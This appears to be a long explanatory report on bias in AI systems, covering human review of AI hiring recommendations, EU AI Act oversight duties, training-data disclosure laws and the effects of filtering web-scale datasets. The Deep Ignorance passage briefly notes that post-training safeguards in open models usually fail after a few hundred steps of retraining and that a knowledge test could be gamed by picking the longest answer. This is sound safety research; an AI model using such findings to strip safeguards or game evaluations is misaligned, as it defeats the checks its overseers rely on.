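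*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same data, found that more experienced experts relied on the AI less. The paper also notes that people relied on automation more when rushed in some earlier experiments and less in others. A countdown for each image may not have the same effect as working through a long day's queue.

### Can a review requirement protect a bad system?

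If review often fails, requiring it could do harm by making a flawed system seem safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each output. Others give officials discretion to override the algorithm, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

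Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. Police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. When US judges override algorithms, they frequently do so to detain people the algorithm recommended for release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score, adding a bias of their own.

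Green argues that requiring human review legitimises flawed systems and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who use them. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court acknowledged concerns about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score may only support decisions a judge would have made anyway, there is no reason to use it.

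The newer experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers, although not every study does. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His claim that review requirements lead governments to adopt bad systems is harder to establish. In *Loomis*, a court used human discretion to justify a tool, but we don't know whether it would have banned the tool without that argument.

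Green proposes that an agency first publish its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that the planned form of human review works, and that it start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would move the main decision from a reviewer looking at a single case to an institution that can examine the whole system. He does not want to replace reviewers with fully automatic decisions.

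### Could better-designed review work?

Defenders of human review can fairly argue that these experiments tested weak versions of it. Most participants saw one case at a time, with the AI's advice already on the screen, and had no way to stop the system. An employer could change each of these conditions.

The strongest case for human review is in monitoring aggregate outcomes. In the example with acceptance rates of 38% and 22%, about 125 decisions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points, similar to many that Arcuschin and colleagues found, an employer with an acceptance rate of around 30% would need about 3,700 decisions per group. The employer would also need to know each applicant's group. Real applicants differ in more than race or gender, so a gap would be a reason to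 investigate further, for example with paired tests, but wouldn't prove that the model was biased.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring but did not test it. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the same project, also suggests giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. That might reduce the reviewers' preference for applicants from their own country, which no change to the model could remove.

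Another option is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's. The Washington results give this some support, because people without advice showed no significant racial preference. But the European professionals favoured some groups even without advice, so independent judgements may not be fair. Reviewers may also change their judgement after seeing the AI's. The pathology experts first judged every image alone, yet in their final estimates they gave the AI almost as much weight as their own first answer. However, their two judgements were two weeks apart, and an expert who had just written down an answer might defend it more firmly. A written first judgement would at least let a supervisor count how often the AI changes people's minds and see which groups those changes favour.

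Working with a biased AI may also affect later judgements. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, people who received biased advice without explanations then shifted towards the same bias when choosing alone, while those who also saw explanations shifted away from it. This analysis covered only 130 participants, and they made their unaided choices straight after the advice, so it is unclear how long either effect would last.

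None of these experiments let participants halt the system. The power to do so would be valuable once somebody had found a problem, since overriding one decision does not change later ones. But it does not help anyone find the problem, and someone reviewing individual decisions is usually in a poor position to find it. The power probably belongs with whoever monitors the system's overall results.

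The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. An employer that requires a written justification to reject a recommendation, but only one click to accept it, should expect reviewers to accept more recommendations.

### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software for sifting CVs. These duties, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 for such uses, fall on both the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

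- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A separate article requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary skills. Article 14 requires confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and it allows exceptions for police and border control.

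The AI Act closes part of the loophole that Green describes. The EU's older data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person can take a decision outside the rule. Under the Commission's draft guidelines for the AI Act, published in May 2026, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person is involved (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). An employer therefore can't avoid the high-risk duties by having someone approve the software's choices. The draft is not binding, and the Commission has not yet published its guidance on how to comply with those duties.

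A provider could supply much of what Article 14 lists with training, a warning, an override function and a stop button, but the experiments give little reason to think these would prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants knew that the generic model used gender and nationality, could see how it graded both, and were free to reject its advice, yet the advice still changed whom they chose. Being aware of a risk does not necessarily change behaviour. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports a hiring experiment in which people were either reminded that they were responsible for the decision or told about the AI's possible shortcomings. Neither changed the link between how much of the available information people looked up and how well they chose.

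Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, while the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and management. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on an AI, a regulator would have to know what the right decision was, and in hiring there is often no agreed answer. They suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

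Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which courts and regulators could read in different ways. If it is enough that reviewers have the right information and controls, most providers could probably comply. A stricter reading would require reviewers to prevent discriminatory outcomes, and none of these experiments shows people doing so reliably one case at a time. The duty to let reviewers monitor for unexpected performance could support a more useful reading, under which the system must show them acceptance rates by group as well as individual files, although Article 14 does not mention such rates.

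## What can outsiders check under training-data disclosure laws?

Explanations and human review often fail to reveal a model's bias, so an outsider might want to examine the training data instead. Two recent laws require AI companies to describe that data publicly. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

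Both laws have aims besides reducing bias, such as protecting privacy and copyright. Most summaries published so far are too general to show which groups the data leaves out or how it portrays those it includes.

### What the two laws require

Developers covered by AB 2013 must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, any cleaning or processing, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers can give size ranges instead of exact numbers. None of the topics covers which groups appear in the data.

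Yet concern about bias was one of the reasons for the law, according to the history in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A judiciary committee saw disclosure as a way to reduce bias, and the California Labor Federation supported the bill partly because employers might use AI trained on biased data to hire and assess workers. Opponents objected that the bill was technically unrealistic and threatened trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and later allowed the size ranges.

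The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in under the EU law. One stated aim is to help companies that build products on a model assess the diversity of the model's training data and prevent discrimination. Developers must describe the languages in the data. They must also describe its national, regional or demographic characteristics, but only where the information is relevant, practicable to provide and "readily available". For web pages they crawled themselves, they must describe the content, including its demographic characteristics, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken.

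A developer that uses a ready-made public dataset, such as a Common Crawl release, usually has to give only the dataset's name and a link. The developer reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The form does not require the exact mix of sources. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the European think tank Open Future criticised the broad ranges. It had proposed precise figures for size and composition.

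The form also doesn't require developers to explain most of their data selection. They must describe how they remove illegal content and respect copyright opt-outs, but not the quality filters that can favour some sites and languages over others.

### Reading the summaries line by line

Two California summaries describe their sources in similar terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, with commissioned and synthetic data counted as proprietary. Either description could fit a dataset drawn mostly from American news sites or one drawn equally from every continent.

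On size, OpenAI refers to trillions of tokens. The total doesn't show how much of the text is by or about any group.

OpenAI states that the purpose of its data is to help its systems understand language and the world. Inflection AI states that its data furthers a mission to unite emotional intelligence with IQ. Readers can learn about the companies' ambitions from these statements, but not who is in the data.

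In its California statement, which Shen and colleagues quote, Google acknowledges that some datasets include personal information. OpenAI mentions steps to reduce such information in its summary. Outsiders can't tell from either line whose information is involved, or whether the data describes some groups more negatively than others.

It can also be hard to tell which model a summary describes. Google's statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising tools to Gemini. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, applies the same description of data types and quantities to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers can't use it to find out how the data differs between releases.

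None of these lines would have shown that crime words are overrepresented in LAION-400M's captions for people perceived as Black, as Girrbach and colleagues found. Anthropic's California summary is more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's, but Shen and colleagues judge that even Anthropic's gives outsiders too little information to change how companies use data.

The EU summaries could be more useful if developers filled in the whole form. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), none named the specific websites the developer had crawled. Most mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without identifying the version.

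Common Crawl's archive is public, so an outsider who knew which crawls a developer used could look for bias by downloading the same pages, sampling them and counting who appears. The counts would not describe the final training data, because the developer may have filtered the pages and mixed them with other sources, but they would measure some of the source material. Outsiders can't do this if the developer discloses only that it used "publicly available data".

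By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had listed 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's got C+ and C, and Claude Opus 5's got C and D+. Pleias, a small French developer, and the Swiss AI Initiative got some of the highest grades, so fuller summaries are possible, at least for developers willing to be open about their data. AIAL also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none.

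*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method, which was designed to assess whether summaries support transparency, accountability and the exercise of legal rights. The grades do not measure bias, so a developer could get an A for clearly describing a badly skewed dataset.

### What outsiders would need to see

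Shen and colleagues rank disclosures by how much access they give to the data. The last column of the table applies their levels to bias.

| Access | What outsiders get | What it could show about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | Size, types of source, processing | Whether the sources are obviously narrow |
| Supply chain information | How, when and from whom the data came | Who collected and labelled it |
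| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether an item is in the data | Whether known material from different groups got in equally often |
| Partial access | Samples or selected datasets | Each group's share and portrayal, if the sample is large and random |
| Full access | The whole dataset | The same, including rare combinations |

AB 2013 and Article 53 require only the first two. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the mismatch between a law's aims and the information it requires.

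Auditors could use membership queries to look for bias. Suppose an auditor lists 500 local news sites that serve mainly Black readers and 500 that serve mainly White readers, and asks whether a page from each is in the dataset. If the answer is yes for 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, the auditor has found a large difference in inclusion rates. But the result depends on how the auditor chose the sites, and it does not show how much of the dataset each group supplies.

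An auditor needs a random sample to estimate how much of a dataset each kind of content makes up. A developer who picks the examples can make almost any dataset look balanced, but in a random sample every item has the same chance of selection, so the proportions should be close to those of the whole dataset. The sample must come from the data the model was trained on, after filtering and with repeated sources counted each time they were used. A sample from the raw crawl would miss any skew that the filters added.

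The sample must also be large, because most items have nothing to do with the question. Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of pictured nurses are women. The number of items needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2q}$$

where $p$ is the share of women among the pictured nurses, $m$ is the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level, and $q$ is the share of all items that show a nurse. If $p$ is 50%, a margin of 3 percentage points requires about 1,070 pictures of nurses. If one item in 10,000 shows a nurse, the auditor has to sample about 10.7 million items to get them.

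Studying smaller groups requires far larger samples. If 5% of those nurses belong to a particular minority, measuring how often their captions are negative with the same precision requires a sample up to 20 times larger, or about 213 million items. Accepting a margin of error of 10 percentage points would reduce this to about 19 million. Girrbach and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing occupations by race, even with 200 million labelled people.

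### Does a fair model need representative data?

Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. They do not test this, but experiments by Ceccon and colleagues support both parts of the claim, at least for small datasets.

A dataset can include the right number of people from each group and still teach a model to treat them differently. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled some high-earning women as low earners, the gap between men and women widened sharply. A disclosure that gave only the share of women would have been the same before and after the relabelling.

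Unrepresentative data can also produce a model that treats groups about equally. When the team removed most of the women instead, the gap hardly changed. Developers can compensate for having too few examples from a group by giving those examples extra weight during training. In the earlier lending example, Black borrowers made up 12% of customers but only 2% of records, so the bank could give each of their records six times its original weight. That restores their overall influence, but the model still learns from only 200 Black borrowers' histories.

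The content of the data still matters. Girrbach and colleagues could predict much of the pattern of gender bias in CLIP from simple counts of which words appeared with women and men in LAION-400M. Counting only how many women and men appeared in the dataset would not have shown those associations.

Outsiders can test a model's outputs for discrimination without any disclosure, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with paired applications. Access to the training data would be more useful for finding out where a bias came from and whether the developer could have prevented it.

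### Who checks the summaries?

Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what anyone makes sure they disclose accurately. AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. The state attorney general will probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

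Companies also have a reason to disclose as little as possible. A detailed summary could help authors sue for copyright infringement, and losing such a case might cost far more than the penalty for a vague summary.

The AI Office's enforcement powers may have made companies more willing to publish something. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no EU summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press. All three now have. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. AIAL's count doubled between August and December, although new models and continued searching probably explain some of the increase.

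Checking that a summary exists is much easier than checking that it is true. The AI Office can verify whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data. Outsiders can't determine whether a work was in the data by prompting the model either, because a model can learn from a page without repeating it, and Shen and colleagues cite evidence that models can also reproduce passages that were not in their training data.

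Food labels show how hard it can be to check disclosures even when the product is easy to test. Shen and colleagues report that 48% of the products the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. US regulators later gave up on random sampling. Training data is harder to check than food because only the developer has all of it, while anyone can buy a food product and have a laboratory test it.

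Even an accurate summary might change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Consumers may not understand the summary, or may have no better alternative if every leading model learns from much the same web pages. Developers can also make disclosures so general that they cover everything. After sesame became subject to US allergen labelling, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked less by over-reporting it than by leaving it out. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company from accusations of hiding something, but readers learn little from it.

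Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format for disclosures, a single website for all of them, and more support for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them. AIAL is already doing some of this work, but it had to search for the summaries one by one.

### Has transparency got worse?

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The index's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a description of Anthropic's web crawler, but notes that the company's privacy documentation does not identify specific data sources for Claude 4.

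The 18-point fall does not mean that the typical company became that much more secretive. The 2025 edition added indicators, including some about how companies acquire data, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies score 58 each and the next edition replaces three of them with newcomers that score 18, the average drops to 46 even though no company has changed what it discloses. Harder indicators could lower it further.

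The index would have to compare the same companies on the same indicators to measure a real decline. The 2025 scores are better evidence that disclosure was poor than that it had worsened. They also predate AB 2013 taking effect and the EU's power to issue fines, so they can't show whether either law has helped. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) was still citing the 2025 edition in late October 2026.

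### xAI's case against AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block AB 2013. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), describes training datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that forcing it to disclose them would amount to taking its property, that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that the requirements are too vague. In a later filing, it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

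The state's lawyers treat the summaries as factual information about a product, which governments can more easily require companies to provide than other kinds of speech. They argue that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where biases might come from. They also point out that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing for greater transparency, according to its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

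In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only the temporary suspension, but legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that the court's reasoning could undermine other AI transparency laws.

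The summaries published so far make xAI's fears look exaggerated. If a page as general as OpenAI's is enough to comply, a competitor could learn very little from it. xAI has already published a similar summary in the EU, for Grok 4.5, which AIAL graded C for both transparency and usefulness, about the same as its rivals' summaries.

But the same vagueness weakens the state's claim that the summaries help people find the sources of bias. xAI also argues in its lawsuit that the law does not explain how the information would be valuable to consumers. If California required enough detail to reveal under-represented groups, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's trade-secret argument would also be stronger.

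### Reasons, inventories and samples

Orr argues that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not make companies accountable, because it would not show why they made their choices. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how those crawlers select pages. Dataset documentation also tends to present improvised decisions as an orderly plan, which hides the points where someone could have chosen differently.

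A list of Common Crawl's pages would not have revealed that it ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which Baack learned about partly by interviewing its staff. Knowing the rule lets people object to it or propose another one. Still, Girrbach and colleagues measured LAION-400M's skews from its contents, without needing to know why it was made that way. Outsiders need a dataset's contents to find out whether it is skewed, but they also need to know its makers' reasons if they want to argue about what the makers should have done.

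Others object that detailed inventories would be impractical, especially for small developers. Mullin (2025) makes this case in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. AB 412, a separate California bill about copyrighted works in training data, did not advance in 2025. Mullin welcomed the delay because he saw the bill as a threat to small developers.

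It can also be hard to define what belongs in an inventory. Shen and colleagues note that a search for exact phrases would miss a paraphrase or translation of the same article. Tracking every passage would give better answers but require more computing. The Commission chose not to require details of individual works because it thought this would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires.

LAION published the links and captions for all of LAION-5B, so even a very large dataset can be disclosed. For companies with private datasets, copyright claims, privacy and competition are probably larger obstacles than size. Those are good reasons not to publish everything, but checking for bias doesn't require an inventory of every work. A regulator or approved researchers could draw a random sample under confidentiality rules and publish only counts, such as how often each group appears with words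 about crime. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU's summary form provides for this.

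## What does filtering a web-scale dataset achieve, and what does it damage?

The EU's public summary doesn't require developers to describe their quality filters, even though filters drop most of what a web crawler collects. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a large English dataset built from Common Crawl. Filtering removed about half of the documents for not being in English, then 24% of the rest for poor quality. Some filters for image-text pairs are stricter, discarding more than two thirds of the pairs.

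Filtering improves models on many standard tests and can keep a model from learning about a narrow topic. It does much less to reduce stereotypes, and it often removes more text and pictures from some groups than from others.

### How the filters work

The filters that need the least computation use only a page's address. RefinedWeb excluded every page from 4.6 million blocklisted domains and scored other addresses by searching them for words from a weighted list.

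Rules of thumb then remove text that doesn't look like ordinary prose. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules behind C4, an influential English dataset made from the April 2019 crawl. One rule deletes any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Another deletes any document with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove many menus and error messages, but they would also delete most poems.

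C4's makers also used a word blocklist, which removes a whole document if it contains a single listed word. The filter ignores context, so one use of "sex" can remove a page of health advice for teenagers. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied this blocklist to sentences from Common Crawl that name well-known people. One of the most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's name. The most frequent matches for a second list, meant to catch hate speech, included "married to".

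A quality classifier learns from examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users shared and upvoted at least three times, then dropped pages too different from these. Such a classifier measures how much a page resembles the examples, not whether it is true or useful. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some developers now ask a language model to rate pages against a written description of quality instead.

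Toxicity classifiers usually learn from online comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. They give each text a score, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more abuse but also removes more harmless text.

The usual filter for image-text pairs is the CLIP similarity score, which LAION used. DataComp, a project that compares ways of selecting such pairs, ranks them by this score and keeps the top 30%. An insulting caption can pass if it fits the picture well. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP puts any use in a deployed product out of scope. Yet developers have used CLIP-filtered data to train image generators that have tens of millions of users.

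### Better scores on some tests, worse on others

Developers filter mainly because it tends to produce better models. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured this for the common practice of keeping only images with English captions. They trained image-text models on English-only data and on data in all languages, with ten billion training examples each. The English-only model correctly classified 70.4% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 66.8% for the model trained on all languages. It also found the right caption for a picture more often (59.3% against 55.8%).

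Both tests use mostly Western pictures. On a test of landmarks from around the world, the English-only model scored 43.8% and the all-language model 46.2%. A third model, trained on the same worldwide pictures with captions machine-translated into English, scored 49.5%. The English-only model sometimes mistook non-Western landmarks for Western ones. It mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower, for example.

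The team also tested the models on photographs of household objects from families with different incomes. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects from the richest group of homes and 29.9% from the poorest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. The gap was 27.4 points for the model trained on translated worldwide data. Translation seems to have mattered a lot, because without it the overall score was hardly better than the English-only model's (48.8% against 48.5%). Dropping the language filter may therefore barely improve scores on some tests unless the model can also make good use of the extra captions.

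Pouget and colleagues found that a developer can avoid much of the trade-off by training on worldwide data first and then briefly on English data. These models matched or beat the English-only models on the Western tests and did better on the worldwide tests.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with a CLIP filter. The researchers used CLIP to select five billion pairs with English text from 100 billion image-text pairs. The resulting model did best on Western tests, but worse on tests of cultural diversity than a model trained on English pairs chosen without the filter. A different filter, trained on multilingual data, also reduced performance on the diversity tests, so CLIP's training on English captions isn't the whole problem.

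The same risk exists for text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers mostly judge text quality by the trained model's scores on broad tests, such as exam questions. These tests are unlikely to contain African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A filter could remove nearly all of it without lowering the scores that developers use to choose filters.

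### Removing a narrow topic

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that filtering can make a model safer. The researchers tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The team first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 relevant scientific documents. Software then searched the training data for these terms and flagged documents with enough matches to need a further check. About 92% had too few. The stricter version of the filter dropped every flagged document. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and cleared nearly half, which reduced the share dropped at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

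The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The usual test of this knowledge was too easy to game, since a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. On a harder version that didn't show the answer choices together, the models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing. On unrelated tests, they did not do noticeably worse than the models trained on unfiltered data.

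The filtering was also hard to undo. Another 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material did not fully reverse it, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. That matters for open models, which anyone can download and retrain. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might look it up. The models were also small, and multiple-choice questions can't measure whether someone could use a model to do harm.

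### Why stereotypes are harder to filter out

Facts about how to modify a virus appear in relatively few documents, which share unusual technical terms. If a filter removes those documents, the model has little else to learn the facts from. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why their method worked. They think filtering is much less effective against general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise knowledge. As evidence, they cite their tests of models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones.

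Stereotypes, which O'Brien and colleagues did not study, should be even harder to remove, because they can come from items that are all harmless. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of nurses, and 800 of them show women. A filter that drops a fifth of the pictures of each gender for poor captions leaves 640 women and 160 men, so women still make up 80%. Bringing the share down to half would require rebalancing the dataset rather than filtering it, by dropping 600 of the original pictures of women even though each is harmless.

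C4 shows that a skew can survive heavy filtering. Dodge and colleagues gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions that each compared people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The questions gave no evidence either way, but the model tended to associate "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. The team then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Positive words made up 73.2% of the combined count for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab".

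The gap also existed in C4's *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 percentage points, but not in its Al Jazeera articles. A blocklist or quality classifier is unlikely to remove the *New York Times*. The comparison covers only two groups and doesn't prove that these paragraphs caused the model's answers. Some of the negative words near "Arab" may also come from news about wars, so the skew could largely reflect accurate reporting.

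Quality filters don't reliably remove openly offensive text either. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two quality filters like GPT-3's, and both were more likely to keep sentences that blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged than sentences in general. The filter trained on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences. The one trained on pages popular with Reddit users kept 69% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences. Some of the flagged sentences were probably harmless, since blocklists and toxicity classifiers make many mistakes.

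Leaving out the quality filter doesn't remove stereotypes. When Wang and colleagues trained models on their unfiltered data and tested them on random pictures, the models matched the pictures to the label "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time. The figure was about the same with one billion training pairs as with 100 billion.

### What small error rates do to a billion documents

Suppose that 0.1% of a dataset of one billion documents, or one million, are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 950,000 harmful documents and leaves 50,000. It also drops 9.99 million good ones. The share of dropped documents that are actually harmful is

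$$\frac{hs}{hs+(1-h)f}=\frac{0.001\times 0.95}{0.001\times 0.95+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 9\%$$

where $h$ is the share of documents that are harmful, $s$ is the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ is the share of good documents it wrongly flags. The result is low because good documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

The filter could still be worth using. It cuts harmful documents from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000, and a developer with a billion documents can easily spare 1% of the good ones. The loss matters more if it falls heavily on one group. If a community supplies 20 million of the good documents and a quarter of those wrongly removed, it loses about 2.5 million, or 12.5% of its good documents.

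A second check can reduce the number of good documents lost. Suppose a better classifier reviews everything the first filter flags, clears 90% of the good documents and confirms 95% of the harmful ones. The loss of good documents falls from 9.99 million to 999,000, and nearly half of what the filters drop is now harmful. But the second classifier also restores 47,500 harmful documents, which almost doubles the number left in the dataset. O'Brien and colleagues' milder filter works in these two stages.

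Errors can also build up over several filters. Suppose a developer applies five in turn, each of which wrongly drops 5% of one group's documents and 1% of everyone else's. The shares that remain are

$$0.95^5\approx 77\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^5\approx 95\%$$

so the group loses about 23% of its documents and the others about 5%. If the group supplied 10% of the good documents at the start, it supplies about 8.3% at the end.

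This calculation assumes that each filter makes its mistakes independently. If all five would wrongly drop the same documents, the group loses only 5%, because the first filter has already removed them. Real filters seem to fall somewhere between these two cases. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's data, one toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of what another flagged. The calculation also assumes that every filter removes the same group's documents at a higher rate, which isn't always true.

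### Whose text and pictures get dropped?

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. The blocklist reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, but it removed 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept, presumably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word.

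The blocklist may remove much more text in some dialects than in others. Software used by Deas and colleagues labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language in the version of C4 without the blocklist, and 280,604 in the version with it. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of the documents with this label, nearly five times the overall rate.

The labels are often wrong, however. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the documents that the software had labelled as being in the dialect, and found features of it in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 37% therefore includes a lot of text that isn't in the dialect, and rap lyrics may explain part of the loss because they often contain words on the filter's list.

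Filtering may also have removed some text that did more harm than good. The three speakers judged a higher share of documents to be stereotyped or inappropriate in the unfiltered version than in the filtered one, although they often disagreed about individual texts. They still judged about a quarter of the African American Language texts left after filtering to be stereotyped.

Quality classifiers can favour people with more money and education. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested a filter like GPT-3's on writing from US schools. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, the filter was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban areas. This is unsurprising for a classifier trained on Wikipedia and popular web pages, since students who write about local matters in a local style will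 sound less like those sources.

Different filters can have opposite effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how often each filter removed sentences that named well-known men and women. They counted people from Western and postcolonial backgrounds separately, and included African Americans in the postcolonial group. The table gives the percentage of mentions removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
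|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
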